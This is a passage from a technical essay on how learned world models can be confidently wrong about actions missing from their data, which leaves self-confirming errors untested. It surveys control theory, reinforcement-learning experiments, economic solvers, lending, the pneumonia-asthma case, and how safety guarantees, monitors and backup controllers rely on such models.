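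The log can show that an off-path prediction is untested, but not that it is wrong. For a model with adjustable parameters, the usual tool is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much the data reveal about each combination of parameters. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to identify problems in which the best policy produces enough information by itself. For the boiler with a fixed gain, the matrix shows no information in the direction (k, 1).

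Vignola and colleagues add a second matrix, which measures how much an error in each direction would worsen the controller's performance. An engineer can then ignore missing information that has no effect on performance, but has to recompute the second matrix whenever the objective changes.

Using either matrix means assuming that the model has the right form. Suppose the engineer is sure that a = 1 and estimates only b. With a gain of 0.618 and a closed-loop factor of 0.382, the estimate is b = 1, and its standard error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. But the data would look the same if the heater were unplugged, with a = 0.382 and b = 0. In nonlinear systems, the matrix also describes only models close to the current estimate. Wang and colleagues deal with more distant models by assuming that the learner starts with an exploration policy that can identify the parameters.

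*Coverage counts* need no such model. The system counts how often each state-action pair has occurred, and a count of zero marks an untested prediction. This works well for a robot with two routes. When loads and brake pressures vary continuously, almost every exact pair has a count of zero, so the engineer has to group similar pairs, and the groups can hide the gap. The robot that always brakes in proportion to its load has carried every load and used every pressure, and only a joint count shows that it has never braked gently with a heavy parcel. The data behind a high count can also be out of date, since a route that was slow a hundred times last year may be fast now.

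Another method is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, on the same log and look for predictions on which they disagree. Suppose each model fits a and b for the boiler by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error. Adjustments along the unexcited direction don't change the error, so gradient descent never makes them. The models therefore still differ in that direction by as much as they did at the start, and their disagreement correctly shows that the log doesn't determine the parameters there. The size of the disagreement depends on how widely the designer spread the starting values.

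The signal disappears if something other than data makes the members agree, such as the small penalty on large parameter values that engineers often add. With a gain of 0.618 and the true plant (1, 1), the penalty makes every member converge to almost the same estimate, about (0.28, −0.17), which is the point closest to zero on the line of models that fit. Because the second value is negative, every member wrongly predicts that turning up the heater cools the boiler.

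Even a reliable warning is the same whether the bridge takes 6 minutes or 15. If a cautious policy responds by avoiding the bridge, the warning never goes away.

### What a cure has to add, and what it costs

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models after seeing data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Since data from the unchanged loop leave that ratio at 1, there are only two ways to change the odds. One is to start from different odds, using prior knowledge such as the load limit on the bridge's plans. The other is to obtain data that the two models predict differently, either through new actions or from outside the loop, for example from an inspector or from another robot that does use the bridge. (The cost-biased estimators described earlier use a built-in preference for favourable models to bring about new actions.)

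When the model's error is large, new actions can expose it with little added loss. Suppose the boiler's controller, with its model (1, 1), adds random noise of variance s to its adjustments while the heater is unplugged. The evidence against the model grows by s/2 per step. At s = 0.01 and a 1 percent error level, detection takes about 920 steps on average. The noise adds 0.01 to the loss at each step, or 9.2 in total. Once the controller detects that the heater is unplugged, its loss per step is 0.447 lower, which makes up for the noise in about 21 steps. Halving the variance would double the length of the test, so the total added loss would still be 9.2.

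The controller must accept a larger loss to detect a smaller error. For example, the rival plant (1 + 0.618δ, 1 + δ) behaves just like (1, 1) under the usual gain. The evidence per step is only δ²s/2, so the total loss from detection is proportional to 1/δ². A controller that ignores the difference uses a slightly wrong gain and loses an amount proportional to δ² per step, or Tδ² over T steps. When δ² is about 1/√T, both losses are of order √T, so the controller can't avoid a loss of that size. Over a million steps, this δ is about 0.03.

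The proof of the √T limit in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) uses this kind of argument. The limit also grows with the size of the system. It is of order √(d_u²d_xT), up to logarithmic factors, for d_u inputs and d_x state variables. A certainty-equivalent controller that adds plain random noise achieves this rate.

The earlier rough calculation with shrinking added noise assumed that the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved this for small model errors in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. Before that, Dean and colleagues had only a bound proportional to the error itself, which led to regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 under the squared bound, ignoring constants. The better rate requires estimates that are already fairly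 accurate. With larger errors, a certainty-equivalent controller may fail to stabilise the system, and a more cautious design can be better.

When controller identifiability holds, Vignola and colleagues add noise only for a short initial period, but this period still has to be longer for longer runs. A fixed chance of a bad start, however small, would add an expected loss proportional to the run length T, so they reduce that chance to 1/T². The chance falls exponentially with the number of noisy steps, so the initial period needs to grow only as log T.

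These results apply to systems where a small variation reveals the effect of a large one. In a linear boiler, adding a hundredth of a unit of heat is enough to estimate the effect of adding a whole unit, but a robot can't learn how long a bridge takes to cross by driving a hundredth of the way. Simchowitz and Foster note that in general problems with discrete states and actions, the time needed for the same kind of random exploration can grow exponentially with the number of steps the learner has to plan ahead.

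## Do learned world models show the problem in practice?

The boiler's model has two unknown numbers, while a modern world model is usually a neural network with millions. Typically, an *encoder* compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a *predictor* uses the latent state and an action to predict the next latent state. Some models generate video of the outcome instead. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average prediction error on recorded experience.

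A system can plan with such a model by proposing several hundred action sequences, using the model to predict where each one leads, and carrying out the one predicted to end closest to the goal. It can also train a policy on experience simulated by the model and then use that policy in the world. Both methods rely on predictions about actions that may be missing from the data, and both favour the actions with the best predicted results.

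A world model can be trained on data from the system's own actions or from someone else's, such as an expert's demonstrations. The model influences its own training data only in the first case. A model fitted to an expert's demonstrations can be right about everything the expert did, but the planner follows a different policy, and its experience can contradict the model once it leaves the expert's path. If nobody retrains the model on that experience, the error persists despite the evidence against it. Experiments that use someone else's data can therefore show how wrong a model is about actions missing from the data, but not whether a system would settle on that error when learning from its own actions.

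### How much do the actions have to vary?

A robot with a camera has to learn what the state is as well as how actions change it. Zhang and colleagues prove when a model can learn both from images. In the linear setting described earlier, two conditions are enough if the states are normally distributed and each image fully determines the state.

The first concerns the encoder, which might use a distorted version of the state, such as the square of a position instead of the position. Training favours the features that are easiest to predict. For each direction of the state, let λ be the share of its next value's variance that the current state and action predict. For a distorted feature, this share is at most the square of the largest λ. If the smallest λ is above that limit, the true coordinates are always easier to predict, and training recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. For example,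 if the largest λ is 0.6, the smallest has to be above 0.36.

The second condition is excitation, which means that in any given state the actions still vary in every direction. Let ρ be their variance in the direction where they vary least. If ρ is above zero, a model trained perfectly on unlimited data predicts the average effect of every action correctly.

With imperfect training, a small ρ leaves room for the amplified errors described earlier. The proof builds a model that is wrong in the weakest direction:

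1. Take the true predictor and add an error of D times the difference between the action and the policy's usual action in that state.
2. On the policy's own data, that difference has variance ρ, so the mean squared error rises by D²ρ.
3. If the actions instead vary freely, with variance 1, the error is D².
4. Choose D² = δ/ρ. The error is then δ on the policy's data and δ/ρ on freely varying actions.

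Suppose a driver's steering varies freely in every situation, with variance 1, but braking varies much less, with variance 0.01. A model with an excess error of 0.001 on the driver's log could have an error of 0.1 once braking varies as freely as steering, no matter how thoroughly the log covers steering. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce it.

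In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100,000 transitions with two-dimensional states and actions. They tested four ways of distorting the state into an observation, with five runs for each. They changed how much of the action was random and how much depended on the state, but kept the overall spread of actions the same, so a histogram of the actions would have looked equally varied in every log.

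Models trained without random variation predicted other actions badly, as described earlier, and this affected planning. For each of 180 goals, a planner chose among 210 six-step plans, at least one of which could reach the goal exactly. When the training data had too little random variation, the chosen plan often ended far from where the model had predicted, but with enough variation the average miss almost disappeared. The training data came from a fixed policy, so it never included the planner's own choices.

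### Models that ignore the action

If the state always determines the action, a predictor can fit the data without using the action. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AnyGoal*. Suppose an expert always takes the action π(z) in state z. A predictor that always returns the result of π(z), whatever action the planner is evaluating, makes no errors on the expert's log. But it is useless for planning because it predicts the same result for every plan.

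Nam and colleagues trained world models on expert runs and then tested them on tasks with new goals. In the training task, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In one of the new tasks, Avoid-T, it only has to reach a corner without touching the block. Each position and each action in the new tasks appears in the expert runs, but the combinations are often rare. For example, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it.

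| Planning success, in percent | Push-T | Avoid-T | Place block crosswise on target | Push block away from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 | 56.7 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| Predictor given the true state | 92.7 | 100 | 70.7 | 81.3 |

The first three models work from images, while the predictor in the last row receives the true positions and angles. That predictor always succeeds at Avoid-T, so the failures of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on this task probably come largely from their encoders, which have to interpret unfamiliar images.

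When the agent has to touch the block, even the predictor given the true state does worse. Its short-range prediction error in the crosswise task was 476 times its error on Push-T, although the Push-T error was tiny. In another pair of tasks, the same kind of predictor succeeded 74 percent of the time at inserting a peg and 17 percent at pulling one out.

Nam and colleagues also tested whether LeWorldModel used the action. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine others, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. It changed less in states where the expert's goal left little choice of action. A model that relies partly on the expert's habits would be expected to show this pattern, though in some states a small response may be correct. All the training data came from experts, so these results show an off-path error but not self-confirmation.

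### Accurate predictions, poor plans

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measured how much worse a planner performs when its model is trained only on demonstrated actions. One version of a small model learned from demonstrations of Push-T, drawn from a set of 206. For the other version, half the prediction data came from simulated branches. To create these, Pandya reset the simulator to recorded states, ran the demonstrator's next eight actions with random changes, and recorded the results. Pandya trained 15 pairs of models with equal numbers of updates.

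| Average over 15 training runs | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded actions after 15 steps (normalised) | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Block position error under random actions after 10 steps | 14.8 pixels | 7.1 pixels |
| Correlation between predicted and true ranking of plans | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Share of the target covered when planning | 43.8% | 78.4% |

A test on only the recorded actions would have shown no difference between the two versions. But the same network also contained a policy that imitated the demonstrator, and without any planning that policy covered 72.1 percent of the target, more than planning with the first version did.

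The branches added new states as well as new actions, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Even with the branches, the planner overestimated its chosen plans, predicting 10.9 pixels of progress when they made 1.2. When Pandya kept the learned proposals but scored them with the exact simulator, coverage rose by another 12.2 percentage points. A separate network that only imitated the demonstrator covered 78.3 percent, so the branches only brought the planner level with imitation. Neither training set contained actions that the planner had chosen.

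A model's average error can also be misleading because planning depends on the differences between actions' predicted outcomes. Suppose two routes take 10 and 12 minutes. A planner would choose the faster route using a model that predicts 20 and 22 minutes, but the slower route using one that predicts 12 and 10, even though the first model's mean squared error is 100 and the second's is 4.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split prediction errors into a part that all plans share and a part that differs between plans. They tested four families of models on four tasks, with 256 starting points per task and 300 candidate plans from each. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model family and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the part that differs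 ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

Results for the other ten combinations were inconclusive, and a separate test of LeWorldModel favoured correcting the shared part on two tasks. A shared error can matter when the planner compares predicted end points with a goal. Suppose two plans really end 1 and 3 metres past the goal. A model that places both end points 3 metres too far back predicts that the first plan ends 2 metres short of the goal and the second ends exactly at it, so the planner chooses the second plan, which is worse.

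These models did use their action inputs, since hiding or shuffling the actions increased the prediction error in all 20 combinations of model and task that Min and colleagues checked. But some models got the effects of the actions wrong. On a navigation task, the differences DINO-WM predicted between actions were about the right size but pointed in largely the wrong directions. A test that only checks whether a model responds to actions would not detect this error.

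The most extreme mismatch between prediction error and planning success arose when Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps its latent states spread out. The latent states collapsed and became very easy to predict, so prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but planning success fell on every task. In the comparisons of plans, the models had already finished training, so here too the planners' choices did not affect what the models learned.

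### What a realistic video can hide

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) collected clips with a policy that took a default action in all but a fixed share of them, and they controlled that share. They trained a video model on the clips and used it to predict the outcomes of candidate actions. The table shows the average regret of the choices based on these predictions over four tasks, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1.

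| Share of clips with a non-default action | Regret |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.26 |
| 0.5% | 0.69 |

On a simulated table-top pushing task, good-looking videos didn't identify good decisions. The 22 percent of decisions whose videos scored best on a standard measure of image fidelity had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. A score based on the model's estimated error and the coverage of its data identified good decisions much better. The 22 percent of decisions that passed on this score had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

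More computation didn't make up for missing data. At the lowest coverage, raising the number of candidate actions from 16 to 128 left regret at about 0.75. At medium coverage, the same increase reduced regret from 0.45 to 0.30.

Kim and colleagues then allowed 300 new clips at the lowest coverage, retrained the model and compared several ways of choosing those clips. Two of them used the planner's own choices, so for one round the model learned from data that its own planner had selected. Taking the action that the model ranked best reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.34. A more cautious planner, which stayed close to the original policy, reduced it only to 0.41. Collecting clips where the data were thinnest reduced regret most, to about 0.30. Choosing clips where the model was most uncertain reduced it to 0.38, which suggests that the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to the gaps in its data.

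### What changes when an agent collects its own data?

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that collect their own data with agents that learn from another agent's. All of them used DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside its world model. The 31 simulated tasks included walking, handling objects and simple games.

An *Active* agent acted in the environment, added the results to its data and kept learning. A *Passive* agent had all the Active agent's data from the start but never acted during training. A *Tandem* agent received the same data in the same order as the Active agent and differed from it only in the random starting values of its network.

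The Passive and Tandem agents did worse in many of the tasks. In a small maze, only the Active agent reached the goal. The places along its final route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent's route and 37 for the Tandem agent's. The Passive and Tandem agents had wandered into parts of the maze that their models had little data on.

The explanation is case (b), where the robot overrates a slow bridge. A policy that trains inside a world model learns to exploit the model's mistakes, so it heads for places where the model predicts too much reward. When the Active agent goes there, it doesn't get the predicted reward, and the new data correct the model. The Passive and Tandem agents' policies also exploit mistakes, but these agents visit those places only during testing, and their models are never trained on the resulting data.

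A model that the Active agent has corrected for its own use may still mislead another agent. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every step of training. The Tandem agent did almost as well as the Active agent on some tasks, but still did much worse on others.

Chen and colleagues let the Passive agent collect its own data at regular intervals. When this made up 10 percent of the data, the agent generally matched the Active agent. They also tried letting it collect data only when the model's error on the agent's current runs was at least 1.35 times its error on stored data. The agent then reached similar performance with an average of 5.67 percent of the data coming from its own experience.

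### Which errors does acting on the model leave alone?

The Active agent collects corrective data where its model predicts high reward. It therefore doesn't correct errors like the one in case (a), such as a short corridor wrongly modeled as blocked, or errors about things that don't affect the current task, as in case (c).

The experiments could not have detected such errors, because Chen and colleagues measured each model on routes its own agent took. The Active agent's model had low error on those routes, so it was accurate on-path, which is the second condition for a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent scored higher than the Passive and Tandem agents, but it may still not have found the best policy.

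There are indirect signs that the Active agent missed options. In the maze, it kept to a few routes, while agents with an exploration bonus covered the space much more evenly. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, weighting the exploration bonus equally with the task reward improved performance, especially for Passive agents. Exploring without task reward worked badly on the hard tasks because much of the data was irrelevant to them. The optimistic version of DreamerV3 described earlier also scored higher on Atari games.

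We would expect these improvements if ordinary training leaves undervalued options untested. But exploration could also help by finding rewards sooner or by making the model more accurate in general. A direct test would take a fully trained agent, force it to try the actions it avoids, and count how many turn out better than its model predicted. None of the experiments above did this.

### A solver that checks only its own path

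The clearest case comes from software that solves economic models. In *Equilibrium World Models*, Schaab and Scheidegger study programs that look for a policy satisfying a known set of equations, for example a rule for how much an economy should invest in each situation. A neural network represents the policy. The usual solver works in a loop:

1. It simulates the economy under the current policy.
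2. It measures how far the policy violates the equations in the states that the simulation visited.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce those violations and simulates again.

The solver checks the states that the policy visits and uses the results to update the policy. It stops when the policy satisfies the equations along its own path, even if the policy violates them elsewhere. Simulating the same path for longer doesn't help, because that only checks the same region more thoroughly.

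The first test is a textbook growth model with rare disasters. Productivity occasionally collapses, and the economy can't turn its existing capital back into consumption. The simulation seldom reaches such states, so training does little to correct the policy's errors there. Schaab and Scheidegger made the solver check disaster states and other unusual states as well, which cut the violations in the disaster region by about a factor of ten. A version that checked the extra states without their new learned component achieved almost all of this improvement, so the gain came mostly from the wider coverage.

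The second test is a larger model of several countries that trade with each other, again with rare disasters. The usual solver's violations were about ten times larger in the disaster region than on its own path, and its policy mispriced disaster risk. It did not reach a verified solution from any of its random starting points, while the solver with wider coverage did from nearly all of them.

The gap between the two regions is better evidence of self-confirmation than a failure to converge, which can have other causes. For example, a large change in the policy can suddenly move the simulation into states where the network has had little training.

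In another example, similar to the predictors that ignore the action, people in the economy can pay for protection that makes a disaster less likely. If the network that predicts the future takes only the current state as input, its prediction doesn't change when people buy more protection. Protection then seems to bring no benefit, so the solver reduces it to zero. When the network also takes the action as input, the solver finds the right amount.

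No agent in these economies holds a false belief, and Schaab and Scheidegger call the comparison with self-confirming equilibrium a computational analogy. The solver has an advantage over the robot because it has the exact laws of its world and can create disaster states as needed.

### Loans that a lender never makes

Lenders face the robot's problem with every applicant they refuse, because they only see whether approved applicants repay. In an invented example, a lender gains 10 when a customer repays and loses 60 when a customer defaults. Lending is then profitable if the chance of repayment is above 6/7, or about 86 percent.

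Suppose the lender's model gives one group of applicants an 80 percent chance of repaying, while the true figure is 92 percent. The model predicts an average loss of 4 per loan, so the lender refuses everyone in the group. The loans would have earned an average of 4.4 each. The model's forecasts for approved customers can all be accurate, so an audit of the loan book would find nothing wrong.

With the two figures reversed, the lender would approve the group, lose 4 per loan and soon notice.

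Old records may not help. If loan officers used to approve a few people from this group after an interview, those people may have been unusually reliable in ways nobody wrote down. Their repayments would then be poor evidence about the rest of the group, as with the dispatcher's log of bridge crossings.

The lender could instead approve 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. Under its model, the expected loss is 400. If 92 of the applicants repay, which would be very unlikely at a true rate of 80 percent, the lender has found both its mistake and a profitable group of customers. It also has to wait until the loans fall due, and if the model was right, some of the applicants will have taken on debts they could not repay.

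## What does a safety guarantee based on such a model cover?

A lender can test its model by making a hundred risky loans. An engineer usually can't run that kind of experiment when a mistake could kill someone, and may prefer a mathematical proof that the machine is safe. But the proof relies on the world model to describe how the surroundings respond to the machine.

### The same policy in the same conditions

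Suppose an engineer proves that, according to the model, the parcel robot has at most a 0.1 percent chance of an accident in its next 1,000 deliveries. If the model is right on-path, it assigns every possible course of events its true probability, for the same reason that two models which agree on-path assign every log the same probability. The total probability it assigns to courses of events with an accident is therefore also correct, so the real chance of an accident is at most 0.1 percent. The model may be badly wrong about the bridge, but that doesn't affect the result because a robot that always takes the road never reaches the bridge.

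A safety guarantee based on such a model holds only for the same policy, starting states and disturbances, such as ice and careless drivers. The model also has to be right about every state-action pair the policy could produce, including pairs with a long-run frequency of zero, because an accident such as driving off a loading platform might happen only once. The guarantee doesn't show that the road the robot takes is the safest route, because that would mean comparing it with routes the robot has never taken.

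### How small errors add up

Learned models are never exactly right, even on-path. The *simulation lemma* limits how far their errors can distort a prediction. It measures the model's error at a state-action pair by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event at the next step. Let ε be the average of this error under the policy's visitation distribution over a run of n steps. Then

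|true chance of an accident − predicted chance| ≤ nε.

We can show this by starting with a run inside the model and replacing the model with the real world one step at a time, beginning with the first step. Each replacement changes the chance of an accident by at most the average error at that step, and after n replacements the whole run takes place in the real world. If ε is one in a million, the run has 1,000 steps, and the predicted chance of an accident is 0.1 percent, the real chance is at most 0.2 percent.

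For rewards between 0 and R with discount factor δ, the same reasoning limits the error in a policy's predicted value to δRε/(1 − δ)². With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the prediction can be off by almost R, out of a possible total of 100R. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration, which related the error to how often the learner had visited each pair.

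A common version of the lemma uses the largest error at any pair instead of the average error, so it holds for every policy. But *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this largest error is hard to assess in practice. A log provides the average error only for the policy that produced it.

### When the policy changes

If no state-action pair is more than C times as frequent under a new policy as under the old one, each pair's contribution to the average error grows by a factor of at most C, so the limit for the new policy is nCε. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves a general version of this.

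For example, suppose the robot crosses the bridge on one trip in 1,000, and its model predicts that accidents never happen. After 15,000 trips without an accident, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one accident in 5,000 trips. If a new policy then sends every parcel over the bridge, the robot crosses it 1,000 times as often, so the upper limit on the accident rate rises to one in five trips.

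The new limit isn't too cautious. If a fifth of crossings ended in an accident and the road were perfectly safe, the old policy would have an accident rate of exactly 0.0002. The 15,000 trips include only about 15 crossings, which is too few to rule this out. To bring the limit for the new policy down to 0.0002, the robot would need 15 million accident-free trips under the old policy, or 15,000 accident-free crossings.

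If the old policy never crosses the bridge, the ratio is infinite and no limit applies. The model's average error on the log can be zero even if every crossing would end in an accident. Dann and colleagues call the guarantee void in this case.

Even a moderate change of policy can produce high ratios. If a robot turns left half the time at each of ten junctions, it reaches the leftmost street on one run in 1,024. A policy that always turns left reaches that street on every run, 1,024 times as often, although left turns were already common at each junction.

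Retraining a policy or giving it a new goal changes its visitation distribution. The boiler's controller became unstable after such a change, and Lucas's objection to economists' policy advice also concerned a change of policy.

### Searching for the worst policy

An engineer who doesn't know which policy will be used next may want a limit on the model's error that holds for every policy. Dann and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses a policy. The second player's score is the difference between the policy's real value and the value the model predicts.

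This score provably can't exceed a constant times the most that an error-seeking agent could collect in the real world. At each step, this agent's reward is the model's error, measured by how far the predicted outcomes are from the real ones. The constant depends on how sharply predicted value changes between neighbouring states. An engineer can therefore train an agent to look for the model's errors and use the data it collects to correct them.

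This turns a search over all policies into an ordinary learning problem, but the agent has to act in the real world. It has to drive onto the bridge to find out how wrong the model is about it. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so an agent that finds large errors hasn't necessarily found a policy whose value the model misjudges. The finite-time guarantee for the whole procedure again assumes that the data cover every policy of interest.

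Dann and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside learned models, then tested them on the original simulated tasks. The baseline model learned from a million steps of data collected by a reward-seeking policy, and policies trained in it failed on three of four tasks. When the data came from a policy that sought out the model's errors, the new policies came close to the best possible result on all four. The two methods also fitted their models differently, so the difference in data may not explain the whole gap.

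In a separate comparison on five simulated machines, the training data contained too few examples of situations such as ground contact and joint limits. The error-seeking method reduced prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On a pendulum, its average error over all situations rose by more than a third, although its error in the sensitive situations fell by more than half.

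### The patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. The model was right about their risk under that policy, and a guarantee that this risk was low would have held as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way. But the project aimed to change who got a hospital bed. For patients with asthma, treatment at home was off-path, and without hospital care their risk was much higher than average.

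An accuracy test couldn't have caught this. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They compared five methods on 4,352 patients held out of the training data. About 86 percent of the time, the best method ranked a patient who died as higher risk than a patient who survived, and it too had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the error improved the model's score.

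The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers chose a simpler method, logistic regression. They could have corrected the networks' error about asthma, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have classified them as safe to send home. In the simpler model, anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

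That correction came from medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. (The case isn't a full self-confirming equilibrium, since doctors had chosen the treatment without the model. Had hospitals followed the model, deaths among patients with asthma would have exposed its error.)

### Disturbances and backup controllers

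A disturbance can push a system off-path even if its policy stays the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and the policy is proven safe in the model for n steps, then the policy is safe in the real world for those n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if each delivery has a 0.01 percent chance of taking the robot somewhere its model is wrong, the guaranteed probability of 1,000 safe deliveries is at least 90.5 percent. The calculation counts every such departure as an accident, so it needs no off-path predictions.

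The guarantee still depends on the right ε, and a figure from the old policy's log doesn't carry over to a new policy. With a visitation ratio of 1,000, ε could be as high as 0.1, and the guarantee would then fall to 35 percent after ten deliveries. Disturbances can also become more frequent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles might stop being a good guide if human drivers got used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

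Many machines have a *backup controller* that takes over when a monitor detects trouble. It acts in unusual states, often in ways the main policy never does. Its actions, like the substitute actions of a safety filter, therefore depend on the model where there is the least data.

The robot in the earlier example always brakes in proportion to its load, and its wrong formula for stopping distance fits every normal stop. Suppose its backup brakes more gently so that a heavy parcel won't tip over. With a load of 400 kilograms and a brake pressure of 6, the model predicts a stop in 6 metres, but the robot needs 8, so it hits an obstacle 7 metres away.

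The better the main controller is, the less often the backup runs, and the less data there is on whether it works. To be 95 percent confident that the backup works at least 99 percent of the time, an engineer needs about 300 handovers without a failure. If the monitor triggers a handover once every 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours of operation, or more than 300 years for a single machine. The engineer can instead trigger 300 handovers on purpose, but tests in an empty yard provide little evidence of how a handover would go on ice.

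Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving a self-driving car a backup system with fewer safety rules and a world model whose assumptions are weaker, and so less likely to be wrong. Monitors would check whether the car's surroundings still fit the main model's assumptions and hand control to the backup before the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

A monitor that only compares observations with predictions may react too late. The two agree on-path, and for the robot that overestimates the bridge's strength, the first disagreement could be the bridge collapsing. A monitor that checks whether the log contains situations similar to the current one can raise the alarm before the robot drives onto the bridge.

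### World models in provably safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification within the model.

The world model has to include every possible effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should allow for too many outcomes rather than too few. It also has to represent where it applies and how uncertain its parts are. People should be able to audit it or monitor it while the system runs.

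Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building such a model by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that a machine has learned from data and that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. A specification that holds in every possible world, and so needs no model, ranks at the top. The learned simulator has all the gaps of its data. Higher-ranked models can fill some of those gaps with knowledge from other sources, as doctors did for asthma.

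In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of software-testing tools objects that this approach only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. The speaker would rather study specific threats directly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe.

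The objection is strongest when operating data is the only evidence, because that data can't validate the part of the model that a new policy or a backup controller will need.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the related objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where the model is unreliable. This works if the model's designers know which parts are untested. The verifier will then refuse to approve untested actions, including the ones that would provide the missing data.
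- An AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous shows that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But reliable success doesn't show that a system *has* an accurate model. The robot that wrongly avoids the bridge delivers every parcel, and its model predicts every trip correctly.
- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. This seems the best of the three replies. An engineer can check a written load limit against the bridge's plans, but can't easily do that for an assumption buried in a neural network.

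None of these replies removes the need for experiments or outside knowledge.

One possible shortcut is to have AI write the models. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal world models. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' reference model. Some mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison also penalises a model that divides the same situation into different states. But a verifier could produce a valid proof about any of the 134, whether or not it describes the game correctly.

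The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme in this area. Its original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), treats the world model as the "root of trust" for certification and therefore requires teams of humans to audit it. Because AI had advanced faster than expected, the programme now concentrates on tools that any capable AI could use, rather than on building specialised AI systems (ARIA, 2025).

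Ammann, who set out the programme's current plan in May 2026, expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will still have to check. For physical systems, the plan proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. The certification would then cover the handover between them, but only as the model represents it.

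The first application, cybersecurity, is easier in one respect because much of the world that the model describes is code, and engineers can read the parts that never run. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood long attacks by hired testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. Attackers look for inputs that normal use never produces, so surviving their attacks is better evidence of security than a long record of normal operation.

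*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a model while they act and keep a measure of its error. If that measure comes from the agent's own data, the visitation ratio limits what we can infer from it about the model's error under any other policy.

### Stating where the model has been tested

A safety guarantee can avoid relying on untested predictions by treating every untested state-action pair as unsafe. The engineer lists the pairs with enough data and bounds the model's error on each. In the proof, any step outside the list counts as an accident. The engineer can repeat the calculation for a new policy without knowing its visitation ratio.

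Suppose the robot has made 3,000 accident-free trips of each of three kinds: light parcels by road, heavy parcels by road and light parcels over the bridge. For each kind, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below 0.1 percent. Nobody has tested the bridge with heavy parcels. Half of all parcels are heavy, and the road is closed for 1 percent of trips.

| New policy | Trips outside the tested region | Limit on the accident rate |
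|---|---|---|
| Light parcels use the bridge, and heavy ones wait for the road | 0% | 0.1% |
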